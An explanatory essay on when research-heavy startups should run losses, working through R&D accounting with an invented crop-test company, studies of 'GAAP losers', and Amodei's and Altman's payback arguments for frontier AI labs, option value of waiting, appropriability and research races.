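# Whether fast-growing research startups should run losses, and how investors shape what they spend on research

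## What does it mean for a research company to lose money?

A research startup is a young company whose main work is developing something new, such as a drug, a chip or an AI model. Many of these companies deliberately spend more than they earn for years, using money from investors who expect the research to pay off later. OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop the AI systems ChatGPT and Claude, are the best-known current examples. Economists and investors disagree about when this practice makes sense, partly because people use the word "loss" for at least three different sums.

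Venture capital is money that specialized funds invest in young private companies in exchange for part ownership. The funds usually invest in rounds, and they expect many of their companies to fail and a few to return many times the money invested.

### One company, three losses

Larch, an invented company, sells test kits for crop diseases and does research on new ones. This year its revenue, the amount customers paid for kits, was $100 million. Making and shipping those kits cost $30 million, which is called the cost of revenue. Subtracting this from revenue leaves a gross profit of $70 million. Gross margin is gross profit as a share of revenue, so Larch's is 70 percent. Each extra kit it sells helps cover its other costs, such as research, whereas a company with a negative gross profit loses more money the more it sells.

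Out of the gross profit Larch has to pay for everything else. It spent $60 million on research, $20 million on sales and marketing, and $10 million on administration, meaning managers, lawyers and the head office. These come to $90 million, which is $20 million more than the gross profit. So Larch has an operating loss of $20 million. (Many companies report sales and administration as one line, "selling, general and administrative expense", or SG&A.)

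Larch also had $15 million in financing costs. It paid $1 million of interest on a bank loan. The other $14 million came from its convertible notes, which are loans that the lender may swap for shares. Larch's shares became more valuable this year, so the notes did too, and Larch had to record the increase as a cost, although it paid no cash. Adding the $15 million to the operating loss gives a net loss of $35 million. Someone who reads only that figure will think Larch's business is in much worse shape than it is.

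How long Larch can keep operating depends on its cash burn. Its net loss was $35 million, but that includes costs that used no cash: the $14 million on the notes, $6 million of wages paid in shares, and $3 million for wear on a packing machine. Subtracting these leaves $12 million. Larch also bought the packing machine this year for $12 million in cash. Because it expects the machine to last four years, only a quarter of the price counts as a cost this year. Adding the full price to the remaining $12 million gives a cash burn of $24 million.

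### Why research counts against profit at once

Accountants "capitalize" the packing machine, as they would a factory. They record it as an asset, something the company owns, and deduct its price from profit gradually over its life. But under ASC 730, the part of the US accounting code that covers research and development, a company must deduct most research spending in the year it does the work, however long the results stay useful. *Research and development* (2025), a guide to the rule by the accounting firm KPMG, lists some exceptions, including certain software development costs and research assets that a company acquires by buying another business.

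The rule can also apply to technology a company pays to use. PwC's *US GAAP*, a guide for drug companies, gives the example of a firm that pays $3 million to use another firm's technology for three years. If the technology has no other future use, the firm records the whole $3 million as an expense immediately instead of spreading it over the three years.

US standard setters adopted the rule in 1974 out of caution, because they saw "a high degree of uncertainty" about what any single research project would bring, as Mauboussin and Callahan (2022) recount in *Good Losses, Bad Losses*. Investments in factories can fail too, and some accounting researchers now think there is little basis for treating research differently. But the opposite rule is also risky, because managers who can decide which research counts as an asset can also decide how much profit to report. Members surveyed by the CFA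 Institute, an association of investment professionals, wanted companies to recognize more of these assets but worried about abuse.

### Spreading the research over three years

Suppose Larch's accountants could treat research like the packing machine, and a year's research stays useful for three years. They would charge a third of its cost in the year of the work and a third in each of the next two years. Larch has doubled its research spending each year, from $15 million two years ago to $30 million last year and $60 million this year. This year's charge would include a third of each amount, so it would be $5 million plus $10 million plus $20 million, or $35 million instead of $60 million.

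| $ million | Research charged at once | Research spread over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 100 |
| Cost of revenue | −30 | −30 |
| Gross profit | 70 | 70 |
| Research | −60 | −35 |
| Sales and marketing | −20 | −20 |
| Administration | −10 | −10 |
| Operating profit or loss | −20 | +5 |
| Interest and convertible notes | −15 | −15 |
| Net loss | −35 | −10 |
| Cash burn | 24 | 24 |

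The operating loss has turned into a small profit. The $25 million difference came entirely from growth in research spending. If Larch had spent $60 million in each of the three years, the charge would be three times $20 million, or $60 million, and the loss would be unchanged. If Larch cuts research to $30 million next year, the spread charge will be $40 million, and the adjusted accounts will look worse than the ordinary ones. Spreading improves a company's reported result as long as its research budget keeps rising.

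In *How to Distinguish Between GAAP Losers and Real Losers*, the accounting professors Lev and Gu took the roughly 45 percent of US public companies that report a loss and added back each company's research spending and a third of its selling, general and administrative costs, which they believe buys lasting things such as brands and information systems. (GAAP, for "generally accepted accounting principles", is the name of the US rules.) The share of companies with a loss fell to around 30 percent. Their example is the carmaker Tesla, which lost $976 million in 2018 and spent $1,460 million on research, so adding the research back removes the loss. But a company that spreads the cost of this year's research over several years must also count part of the cost of research from earlier years, a step that popular versions of the argument tend to skip. If Tesla had spent the same amount on research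 in each of those years, spreading the cost would not have changed its loss.

In *When A Loss Isn't Really A Loss*, Gu and Lev (2020) treat research and a third of selling, general and administrative costs (SG&A) as investment, and subtract a charge for earlier research. This turns the software company DocuSign's reported 2019 loss of $208 million into a profit of $97 million, a swing of $305 million. A third of DocuSign's $727 million in SG&A is about $242 million, so research accounts for only about $63 million of the swing. Most of the swing therefore depends on the one-third assumption, which may be about right for the average company but is a guess for any particular one.

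### Do the two kinds of loss turn out differently?

If some losses come only from accounting rules, the companies reporting them should do better afterwards than companies that are failing to cover their costs. *All losses are not alike* (Gu, Lev and Zhu, 2023) tests this on US public companies from 1980 to 2018. The University at Buffalo's press release, *In business, all losses are not alike* (2023), gives the sample as 172,000 firms, but this must mean firm-years (one company's accounts for one year), since the US has never had nearly that many listed companies.

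They recalculated earnings for each loss in the way shown for Larch. According to slides by one of the three, Gu's *The Rise of Intangibles in Economy and What It Means for Accounting* (2023), they added back the year's research, subtracted a charge for research spread over three to five years depending on the industry, and added back a third of SG&A. The slides mention no later charge for that third, and omitting one tilts the result toward profit. The researchers called a company a "GAAP loser" if its loss became a profit and a "real loser" if it still showed a loss. About 40 percent of the losses became profits, according to Mauboussin and Callahan's account of the 2022 working paper.

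The GAAP losers did much better. They were less likely to decline and more likely to get out of loss, and they got more out of their spending on technology and staff than other companies did, profitable ones included. Mauboussin and Callahan report what happened to a dollar in each group's shares between 1980 and 2017, with companies matched for size, industry, year and the ratio of share price to book value. In GAAP losers it became $20.82, in profitable companies $7.65, and in real losers $1.90. Over 38 years that is roughly 8, 5.5 and 1.7 percent a year. (The annual rates they print, 11.5, 7.5 and 2.3 percent, would fit a span of 28 years.)

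Those differences are large, even though the formula counts all research as an asset, including research that came to nothing. But GAAP losers outperformed profitable companies only in the two decades after 1996. From 1980 to 1996 they beat real losers but lagged behind profitable companies, and nobody knows whether their lead will continue over the next two decades. The sample also includes only companies that had already reached the stock market. It leaves out startups that ran through their investors' money and closed while still private, so the figures are little guide to the odds at the stage when venture capital funds invest.

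Gu's favorite example is Seagen, a maker of cancer drugs that made a profit in only one of its 22.5 years as a public company. In 2022 it spent $1.34 billion on research, 69 percent of its sales. Its shares returned 3,700 percent, and Pfizer agreed to buy it for about $45 billion. Seagen shows that a company can lose money nearly every year and still earn its shareholders a large return. It doesn't show how often that happens, because it was picked for its good outcome.

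Gu and colleagues also claimed that, once they had corrected for the accounting, a GAAP loser's earnings were as informative to investors as a profitable company's. This claim is in more doubt. Marton and Starica dispute it in *Accounting for Investments in Intangible Assets*, arguing that Gu and colleagues should have compared how much of the variation in share returns the earnings explain, rather than the size of regression coefficients, which also depends on how much earnings vary within each group. In the 2023 paper's own results, adjusted earnings explain 6.9 percent of the variation in returns for GAAP losers, 8.0 percent for real losers and 15.3 percent for profitable companies. Marton and Starica's separate test, on 87,165 firm-years from 1988 to 2023, also found earnings much less informative for companies with losses, whatever had caused the loss.

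This objection looks sound, but it is about how closely earnings track share prices in the same year, so it doesn't undermine the finding that GAAP losers' shares later did well. Marton and Starica find that among companies with losses, share prices follow revenue, gross profit, and earnings before any charge for long-term investment much more closely than they follow net income. Investors seem to make the correction themselves by looking further up the income statement.

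### What spreading the cost cannot change

The last row of Larch's table is the same in both columns because accounting rules don't change how much cash Larch pays its staff and suppliers. Larch burned $24 million either way. With $48 million in the bank and no new investors, it can continue at this rate for two years, whether or not it counts the research as an asset.

The adjusted profit also depends on the research keeping its value. After this year's charge, Larch's accountants would still carry $50 million of research as an asset: $40 million from this year and $10 million from last year. If a rival brought out a better test that made Larch's work worthless, the accountants would have to write off the whole $50 million at once, turning the year's $5 million operating profit into a $45 million loss. The total charged over the company's life would be the same as if the research had been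 written off gradually. Anyone who defends a loss as investment is therefore making a factual claim about how long the results will last, and for some kinds of research that is only months.

Even research with lasting value can be a bad investment. If other companies of similar risk return 20 percent a year, then 20 percent is Larch's cost of capital, the lowest return its investors will accept. Net present value discounts future income at that rate and subtracts the spending. If this year's $60 million of research will bring in $100 million of gross profit two years from now, that profit is worth $100 million ÷ 1.2², or $69.4 million, today. The net present value is $9.4 million, so the research is worth doing. If the same $100 million arrives one year later, it is worth only $57.9 million today, and the research is not worth doing, even though Larch gets back far more dollars than it spent.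 The $100 million is an average over possible outcomes. A one-in-four chance of $400 million, and otherwise nothing, has the same average and is closer to how research usually goes.

Mauboussin and Callahan built an example that separates reported profit from cash use and value. Company A invests in machines, and company B invests mostly in intangibles such as software and its brand. In the second year A reports an operating profit of 264.5 and B a loss of 5.3, yet both use up 105.8 in cash after investment. At a cost of capital of 8 percent, both are worth 4,705. Company C reports the same operating profit as A every year but has to invest more to get the same growth, and it is worth 985. Ranking the companies by reported profit would put A and C level and B last, even though B is worth as much as A and C is worth much less.

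Their rule is that a company does well to spend more cash than it brings in when its investments return comfortably more than its cost of capital and it can still raise money. Larch's research passes the first test if the $100 million arrives on time. The second depends on whether someone will buy new Larch shares before the $48 million runs out.

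## How can a company lose money every year if each of its products pays for itself?

Spreading Larch's research over three years turned its operating loss into a profit. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic defend their companies' losses similarly, but they match costs to products instead of to years. Both companies are frontier labs, which develop AI models at or near the best available. A model is the system that produces the answers in ChatGPT or Claude. Building one is called training, and running it to answer users is called inference. A lab pays for training before the model earns anything, so in any year it collects income from a model it trained earlier while paying to train the next one. If the next one costs far more, the lab loses money that year, even if the earlier model earned much more than it cost.

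### What Amodei and Altman said

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the best-known version of this argument in August 2025 on John Collison's podcast Cheeky Pint. Suppose a lab trains a model for $100 million in 2023, and the model brings in $200 million in 2024. During 2024 the lab also trains a $1 billion model, which brings in $2 billion in 2025, and in 2025 it spends $10 billion on a third model. The lab loses $100 million in 2023, $800 million in 2024 and $8 billion in 2025. But if each model were a separate company, two would have doubled their money and the third would have just started. Amodei compared this to the usual life of a venture-backed startup, heavy spending and then income, repeated inside one firm.

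Amodei called the example "cartoonish". Its $200 million is revenue, before subtracting the cost of running the model. When Collison suggested that models pay back their cost in nine to twelve months, Amodei wouldn't make a specific claim. A week earlier he had used the same numbers on the Big Technology Podcast and said they weren't Anthropic's, according to The Singju Post's transcript (2025). The example shows how a company with profitable models can still lose money, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic's models are profitable. On the podcast, he did say that Anthropic's models already earned a fair amount more than they cost to run, and that salaries and buildings were small next to the cost of training the next model.

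In February 2026 he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel an example that included running costs. In it, a model costs $1 billion to train, then brings in $4 billion the next year and costs $1 billion to run, so it makes $2 billion over its life. Meanwhile, the lab spends $10 billion on the next model, so "Each model makes money, but the company loses money."

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a weaker claim. At a dinner with reporters in August 2025 he said that OpenAI was profitable on inference, and, as Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025) quotes him, "If we didn't pay for training, we'd be a very profitable company." This means that OpenAI's revenue covers all its costs other than training, but not that its models earn back their training costs. If every model earned back only half of its training cost after all other expenses, Altman's statement would still be true, but Amodei's would be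 false. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) attribute the stronger claim to both men, which goes beyond what Altman said that evening.

Even the weaker claim may have been overstated a little. The forum commenter 827a quoted journalists at what seems to have been the same dinner. They reported that Altman looked to his chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, to confirm that OpenAI made money on its existing models, and Lightcap replied that they were "pretty close". This account is second-hand, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on Altman's remark.

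Altman also defended the losses as a choice. He told the reporters that OpenAI could probably run at a profit and stay ahead if it needed to. The week before, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman hints at positive progress on talks with Microsoft*, he had told CNBC that it was rational to accept losses for a long time while models kept improving so steeply. In December 2025, according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Explains OpenAI’s Bet On Profitability*, he said he expected the losses to end as inference became a larger part of OpenAI's computing, until it "eventually subsumes the training expense". He added that profit would come much earlier if training costs were not growing so fast.

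### The arithmetic

Suppose one generation of models costs C to develop. In the next period it earns a gross profit of m times C, where m is the payback multiple. In that same period the lab pays for the following generation, which costs g times C, where g is the cost growth factor. If the lab has no other expenses, its result for the period is

m × C − g × C = C × (m − g).

The lab loses money whenever g is larger than m. In Amodei's first example, g is 10, and m is 2 if his $200 million counts as gross profit. The lab then loses $0.8 billion in 2024, since $0.1 billion × (2 − 10) = −$0.8 billion, and $8 billion in 2025, since $1 billion × (2 − 10) = −$8 billion.

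Whether a generation is worth developing depends on m and the cost of capital, not on g. The lab spends C now and receives m × C one period later. At a cost of capital r, the net present value is m × C ÷ (1 + r) − C, which is positive when m is greater than 1 + r. If a period lasts a year and investors want a 20 percent annual return, as Larch's do, m has to be above 1.2. So a lab with an m of 2 and a g of 10 is making good investments, even though it will report a loss every year as long as its costs keep growing at that rate.

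But a lab making bad investments would report nearly the same losses. Suppose the $1 billion model in Amodei's example had earned only $0.5 billion in 2025, half of what it cost. The lab would have lost $9.5 billion that year instead of $8 billion. When each generation costs ten times as much as the last, spending on the new model far exceeds what the old one earned, so the yearly result is a poor guide to whether models pay for themselves. To find m, an outsider has to compare this year's gross profit with last year's development spending.

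Amodei's tenfold steps also make the losses larger than actual growth in costs would. He told Patel that compute, the computing capacity that labs use to develop and run models, is growing about threefold a year across the industry. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the hardware and energy cost of a leading model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on AI export controls.

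If g is 3 and m is 2, a lab that spent $1 billion on its last generation loses $1 billion this period. If g were 10, it would lose $8 billion. In the example Amodei gave Patel, a $1 billion model earns $3 billion in gross profit, so m is 3, and a lab whose costs tripled would break even while still growing. These growth figures are per year, though, while g is per generation. If a lab releases a new generation every six months and its costs triple every year, g is about 1.7, but each generation has only half as long to earn its money back.

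### What happens when the growth stops

A lab in this position needs new money every period, and the amount grows by a factor of g each time. If the lab in Amodei's example went on to train a $100 billion model in 2026, it would lose $80 billion that year and $800 billion the year after. Nobody could fund losses growing at that rate for long. Amodei told Patel that compute cannot keep tripling either, in an economy he expects to grow by 10 to 20 percent a year even with advanced AI.

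He told Collison that it could end in two ways. Models may reach a size where they can't get any larger, which leaves a large and very profitable business. Or they may stop improving, in which case the lab has spent a lot on a last model that brought it nothing, and the business goes back to its earlier scale. The table follows his example to the end, for a lab that trains nothing after the $10 billion model.

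| $ billion | Earned by the previous model | Spent on the next model | Result for the year | Total since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 2024 | 0.2 | 1 | −0.8 | −0.9 |
| 2025 | 2 | 10 | −8 | −8.9 |
| 2026, if the last model earns 20 | 20 | 0 | +20 | +11.1 |
| 2026, if the last model earns 5 | 5 | 0 | +5 | −3.9 |

If the last model earns twice its cost, as the others did, that one year's revenue covers all the earlier losses and leaves a profit of $11.1 billion. If it earns only $5 billion, the lab ends up $3.9 billion down, although two of its three models doubled their money. The lab spent $11.1 billion and got back $7.2 billion, or 65 cents on the dollar. The average of the three payback multiples is still 1.5 because it counts each model equally, even though 90 percent of the money went into the last one.

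To break even, the lab needs that model to earn $8.9 billion. Slower cost growth would leave more room for error. If the three generations had cost $1 billion, $3 billion and $9 billion, and the first two had each earned twice their cost, the last would need to earn only $5 billion, a little over half its cost. So a record of profitable models is less reassuring when costs are growing faster, because those models make up a smaller share of total spending.

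The $10 billion model could still have been a reasonable bet. In July 2025 Amodei put the chance that models would stop improving within two years at perhaps 20 or 25 percent. Suppose the model has a one-in-four chance of earning $5 billion and otherwise earns $20 billion. On average it earns $16.25 billion, so m is about 1.6, enough for investors who want a 20 percent return. A quarter of the labs that made this bet would still lose money.

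The $20 billion year in the table also depends on the model selling for a full year after the lab has stopped developing anything new. Patel objected that a lab that didn't train the next model would make a profit for two months and then lose its margins, because it would no longer have the best model. Amodei answered that in the steady state he has in mind, training continues at roughly the same cost for each generation, which makes g about 1. With an m of 2 and a new $10 billion model every year, the lab earns $20 billion, spends $10 billion and keeps $10 billion each year. This is better than a single year of $20 billion, and it means that OpenAI can make Altman's profit without stopping training, as long as g stays below m.

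### The same argument in computing capacity

Compute is by far a frontier lab's largest expense, so people also make the argument in terms of how a lab divides its compute between customers and research. If a lab has a gross margin of 50 percent and no costs except compute, each dollar it spends on compute for customers brings in two dollars of revenue. That pays for the customers' compute and a dollar of compute for research, including training, so the lab breaks even if it splits its compute in half. In general, such a lab breaks even when research's share of its compute equals its gross margin, so a higher margin lets it spend a larger share on research.

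Amodei used this version with Patel. His imaginary lab pays $100 billion a year for compute and uses half of it to serve customers, who pay $150 billion. The gross margin is two-thirds, research takes only half of the compute, and the lab makes a profit of $50 billion. (Real results will also depend on how well the lab forecast demand when it ordered the compute.)

Breaking even gets harder when total compute has to triple every year. Say the lab with the 50 percent margin has 100 units of compute this year and will have 300 next year, half of them for customers. It wants to use as much compute to develop next year's models as those models will use to serve customers, which is 150 units. It also needs 50 units for this year's customers, so it needs 200 units in total, but its revenue pays for only 100.

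The m and g formula applies here too. The 50 units now serving customers equal the research compute of a year ago, so C is 50. At a 50 percent margin they earn a gross profit of 50, so m is 1. Research compute has to triple, so g is 3 and the result is 50 × (1 − 3), a shortfall of 100 units. At Amodei's margin of two-thirds, m is 2 and the shortfall is 50. The lab breaks even at a margin of 75 percent, or at 50 percent if its compute stops growing.

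OpenAI has roughly tripled its compute each year. According to its *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, the company had 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025 (labs often measure compute by the electric power it draws), and its revenue grew at about the same pace. A lab that cannot get enough machines can let cloud companies run its models on theirs and use more of its own for research. But the cloud companies keep part of the revenue, which lowers the lab's margin and increases its cash shortfall.

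A lab doesn't have to match this year's research to next year's customers, and Patel asked why it shouldn't give research an even larger share of its compute. Amodei answered that the returns diminish. He said that raising research's share from 50 to 70 percent would make the model only 1.4 times larger, and the extra $20 billion might do more good serving customers or paying better engineers.

This is hard to reconcile with what he told Collison, that spending ten times as much on a model makes it worth about ten times as much. If value rose in proportion to spending, 1.4 times the training would bring in 1.4 times the revenue, or an extra $60 billion on his $150 billion. Both claims could be true if the lab lacked the compute to serve the extra demand, or if the tenfold rule held only for large jumps in ability, but he didn't say which he had in mind.

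### What has to be true

Dubach points out in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* that Amodei's example works only if every model brings in about twice its training cost and customers pay enough more for each improvement to maintain that ratio. If training costs rise tenfold with each model, gross profit must also rise tenfold for m to stay at 2. If gross profit rose only eightfold each time, m would fall from 2 to 1.6, then 1.28, then 1.02, and the third model after the first would no longer repay investors who want a 20 percent return.

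Amodei expects a tenfold increase because drug companies tell him a model on the level of a smart PhD student is worth about ten times as much to them as one on the level of a smart undergraduate. But he told the Big Technology Podcast that perhaps only 1 percent of consumers would care about that improvement in biochemistry.

The model also has to keep selling until it has earned back what it cost, and rivals can cut that time short. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch models by changing one line of text. A leading model there loses half its share of revenue within twelve weeks, though its sales in dollars fall much less because the market is growing fast. Dubach worries about open models, which anyone can download and run. If one matches a $10 billion model six months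 later, the lab may never double its money.

Amodei calls open models a "red herring" because somebody still has to pay for the machines that run them, and what matters to him is whether a rival's model is better. He expects the cost of entry to limit the market to three or four firms, as in cloud computing, and competition among so few sellers doesn't usually push margins down to zero. But he allowed that the cost of entry could disappear if AI models learn to build new models by themselves.

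It also has to be possible to say what one model cost. Sevilla and colleagues tried to work out the development cost of OpenAI's GPT-5 and found no clean way to do it, because part of the research behind it went into earlier models, some experiments failed, and some of what OpenAI learned will go into later models. (Their rough estimate, made before OpenAI's accounts were known, put m for GPT-5 well below 1.) Zhang and colleagues describe the spending as buying both a particular version of a model, which loses its value within months, and longer-lasting know-how that the developer carries into its next versions. The value of m depends heavily on how the developer divides the spending between the two, and no developer publishes the split.

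Gross profit also has to cover expenses that the formula leaves out, such as salespeople, managers and offices. If these come to S in a period, the result is C × (m − g) − S, so a lab could have m above 1.2 and still be a poor investment. If Amodei is right that salaries and buildings cost little compared with training, S doesn't matter much.

Investors have to cover the losses until g falls below m. In Amodei's example, they have to put in $8.9 billion before the first profitable year, or $88.9 billion if the lab trains one more generation first.

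## When is it better to spend ahead of income than to grow from profits?

Larch could end its operating loss at any time by cutting research. Its gross profit is $70 million, and sales and administration cost $30 million, which leaves $40 million for research. It spends $60 million on research, so it has an operating loss of $20 million, which investors cover. Larch could instead delay that $20 million of research until its profits have grown enough to pay for it. Spending ahead of income is the better choice only if four conditions all hold.

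### The extra research has to pay for itself

The usual test is net present value. At the 20 percent return its investors require, Larch's $60 million of research gains $9.4 million, because it brings in $100 million of gross profit two years later. But Larch can fund the first $40 million from its own profits, so the case for running a loss depends on what the last $20 million adds. Suppose the first $40 million would bring in $80 million by itself. That is worth $55.6 million today, a gain of $15.6 million. The other $20 million then adds only $20 million of gross profit, worth $13.9 million today, and loses $6.1 million. Larch would do better to spend only its own profits, even though the whole budget shows a gain. To justify the loss, the last $20 million of research has to add at least $28.8 million of gross profit.

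Returns usually fall as a budget grows, because researchers try the most promising ideas first. The exception is a project that works only at full size. A drug trial stopped halfway may prove nothing, which would waste the money already spent on it.

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, argued that a risky activity is worth undertaking whenever its expected return beats the market's, however widely the outcomes vary. A founder who puts everything into a project with a one-in-four chance of success will probably lose it all. If a fund owns equal stakes in twenty such projects, each independent of the others, the chance that all of them fail is 0.3 percent. Outside investors who spread their money this way can therefore pay for research that would be too risky for a company's owners to fund alone.

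The test's weak point is the estimate it relies on. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) concluded that he, in his 1959 paper, and Arrow had both been too ready to treat research as a gamble with known odds. In many of the cases economists later studied, the people involved had not imagined the path events took, so they couldn't have put a probability on it. Larch can calculate to the dollar that it needs $28.8 million, but it can only guess whether it will get that much.

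### Waiting has to be expensive

Net present value compares spending now with never spending, but most companies can also spend next year. Say regulators are considering a rule that would make farms test their wheat for a new fungus. Developing the test would cost Larch $100 million. The finished test will be worth $300 million if the rule passes and nothing if it doesn't. The rule has a 40 percent chance of passing.

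If Larch develops the test now, it pays $100 million for something worth $120 million on average, an average gain of $20 million. If it waits a year for the regulators' decision, it spends the money only if the rule passes. It then has a 40 percent chance of gaining $200 million, which averages $80 million, or $66.7 million today at a 20 percent discount rate. Waiting is worth more than three times as much because Larch avoids spending $100 million on a test nobody needs if the rule fails.

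If the chance that a rival takes the market during that year is p, waiting is worth $66.7 million × (1 − p), which falls to $20 million when p is 70 percent. So Larch should develop the test now only if the chance of losing the market by waiting is above 70 percent. A project with a clearly positive net present value can still be worth postponing.

Economists call this the option value of waiting, by analogy with a financial option, which gives its holder the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) argues that the business-school rule of investing whenever the net present value is positive is wrong for spending that a firm can postpone and can't recover. (Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 textbook, *Investment under Uncertainty*, later became the standard treatment.) Pindyck's example is a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget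 a year forever. A widget sells for $100 this year, and from next year it will sell for either $150 or $50, with equal chances. Building now is worth $300 and waiting is worth $386. Here a chance of about 22 percent of losing the market by waiting would be enough to make building now better. The figure is much lower than Larch's because the factory still has some value if things go badly, while Larch's test has none.

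In McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, the value of the project drifts up and down continuously instead of changing once. They found that under reasonable assumptions a firm should wait until a project is worth twice what it costs. McDonald and Siegel's 1982 working paper of the same name gives the formula. For a project whose value has no upward or downward trend, the number of times its cost it must be worth is

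e ÷ (e − 1), where e = ½ + √(¼ + 2(i + λ) ÷ σ²).

Here i is the interest rate (2 percent in the table), σ is how much the project's value typically moves in a year, and λ is the yearly risk that the value drops to zero, for example because another company brings out something better.

| Yearly risk that the market disappears | Value moves about 14% a year | Value moves about 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
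| None | 2.0 times cost | 8.1 times cost |
| 4% | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| 10% | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 28% | 1.2 | 1.9 |

The risk of losing the market enters the formula exactly as a higher interest rate would, and it quickly lowers the value a project must reach to justify investing. But the value of frontier research is probably closer to the right-hand column than to the left. In that column, even a company with a 28 percent yearly risk of losing everything by waiting should hold off until the project is worth nearly twice its cost. The chance that rivals will get there first is therefore a weaker reason to spend early than it sounds, unless the risk is very high or the project is very good.

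All these examples assume that a company learns something by waiting, as Larch learned the regulators' decision at no cost. If the doubt is whether the science works, Larch learns nothing by waiting unless somebody else does the research, but it can pay to find out. If a $10 million pilot study would settle the question within a year, doing the pilot first is worth $56.7 million, still far more than the $20 million from committing the full $100 million at once. Staged financing, in which investors pay in rounds that depend on progress, is based on the same reasoning.

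### The company has to keep enough of the value

Larch's $60 million of research breaks even if it brings in $86.4 million two years later. If rivals copy the new tests and take 14 percent of the expected $100 million, Larch gets $86 million, which is slightly too little to break even. The farmers may be just as well off, or better off because competition lowers the price, but their gains don't go to Larch's investors. Economists use the term appropriability for how much of an innovation's value its developer can keep.

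Nelson argued in 1959 that basic research often turns out to be useful in many fields, while the company that paid for it works in only a few. Arrow added that research produces information, which is hard to sell. Buyers can't judge its value until they have it, and by then they have no need to pay. Using the information usually reveals part of it, and employees take it with them when they change jobs. Patents help only in part. A company that discovers a metal resists heat might charge everyone who uses the metal for that purpose, but it can hardly charge a competitor who gets the idea of testing similar metals.

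Estimates of how much of the value created by their research companies keep vary widely. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998) gives an average private return on research of about 20 to 30 percent a year, compared with about 50 percent for society as a whole, which suggests that companies keep around half. *R&D is a Huge Externality, So Why Do Markets Do So Much*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts their share at about 2 percent.

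A company can do well from research while keeping a very small share of its value, as long as it gets the benefits from the first few years. Suppose research that costs $100 million brings society $50 million a year for a century. A company that kept all of this for just over three years, and nothing afterwards, would earn about 25 percent a year, half the return to society, while keeping only about 3 percent of the total benefit.

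Many pioneers gain no lasting advantage from being first. The British records and electronics company EMI invented the CAT scanner and launched it in the United States in 1973. It lost the lead within six years and left the business in the eighth, and companies that entered later came to dominate the market. In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revision of his much-cited 1986 paper, Teece groups EMI with the makers of the first pocket calculator, the first diet cola and the first personal computer, all of which lost out to followers.

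Teece's explanation starts with how easily others can copy the product. Chemical formulas and some drugs are easy to protect, but he thinks such cases are the exception. When a product is easy to copy, the profit tends to go to whoever owns the factories, sales force, repair network or other things it needs, which he calls complementary assets. For example, an imitator with a national sales force can earn more from an invention than an inventor who lacks one.

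Teece chose these cases to illustrate a puzzle, so we can't infer from them how often pioneers lose. He also names pioneers that won, such as Intel, which invented the microprocessor and still had a leading position more than 30 years later. But he is pessimistic about the kind of technology that frontier labs develop. In *Profiting from Innovation in the Digital Economy* (Teece, 2018), he notes that legal protection is often weak in digital businesses, and that pioneers of technologies with uses across the economy typically keep only a tiny fraction of the value. He lists AI as a possible addition to that group. Much AI software is free to use, so he expects profits to depend on having good data and a distinctive product.

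### Being early has to bring a lasting advantage

Spending ahead of income makes most sense when rivals can follow a company but can't quickly copy what its head start has given it. A company with a patent nobody can get around has little reason to hurry, because it will keep the value of its technology anyway. It can license the technology and build the rest of its business from the income, much as Universal Oil Products did with its refining processes. If copying is easy, a company has a strong reason to hurry but little to gain from it, because a rival that could have reached the market first could also catch up later.

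One such advantage is learning to produce more cheaply. If each doubling of total output cuts the cost of a kit by 20 percent, a company that has made four times as many kits as its rival makes them for 64 percent of the rival's cost. Another is the cost of switching. If a farm cooperative buys 50 kits a year and would have to spend $500 retraining its staff to use another brand, a rival has to undercut Larch by $10 a kit for a full year to cover that cost. Scale helps too, because $60 million of research comes to $60 a kit if Larch sells a million kits and $120 if it sells half a million.

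Any of these advantages can turn out smaller than expected. Experienced staff take what they have learned with them when they leave. Some customers, such as developers on OpenRouter, can switch models with almost no effort or expense, so the AI labs' case for spending ahead of income depends heavily on how long their models stay competitive. Scale is also worth little if the company has expanded the wrong product.

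Teece emphasizes that last danger. Companies in a new industry usually try very different designs until one becomes the standard. Before then, volumes are low, price matters little, and large specialized factories bring almost no benefit. DeHavilland put its Comet jet into service about six years before Boeing's 707, but the design had technical and commercial flaws. By the time the 707 arrived, DeHavilland had committed so much money and reputation to the Comet that it couldn't switch to the winning design, and it didn't even finish second. IBM entered the personal computer market in 1981 with a machine that used no advanced components, and shipped more than 500,000 by the end of 1984. Running losses to try several designs can make sense early on, but losses that pay for scale make more sense once the design has settled.

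### What happens when rivals make the same calculation

So far the example has treated Larch's rivals only as a risk, but in a research race each rival also decides whether to spend. Suppose the first company to develop a certain test will earn $300 million from it. Each company that enters spends $60 million and has a 50 percent chance of success, independent of the others. If several succeed, one of them, chosen at random, gets the patent.

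| Companies in the race | Chance that anyone succeeds | Average prize ($ million) | Total spending | Gain for all together | Gain for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 150 | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| 2 | 75% | 225 | 120 | 105 | 52.5 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 262.5 | 180 | 82.5 | 27.5 |
| 4 | 93.8% | 281.3 | 240 | 41.3 | 10.3 |
| 5 | 96.9% | 290.6 | 300 | −9.4 | −1.9 |

A second company is useful because the first may fail. A third and fourth will also join because each can still expect a profit, though someone who owned all four would close two of them. The fourth company spends $60 million and raises the average prize by only $18.8 million, but it still expects to gain $10.3 million because most of its expected winnings would otherwise go to the other three.

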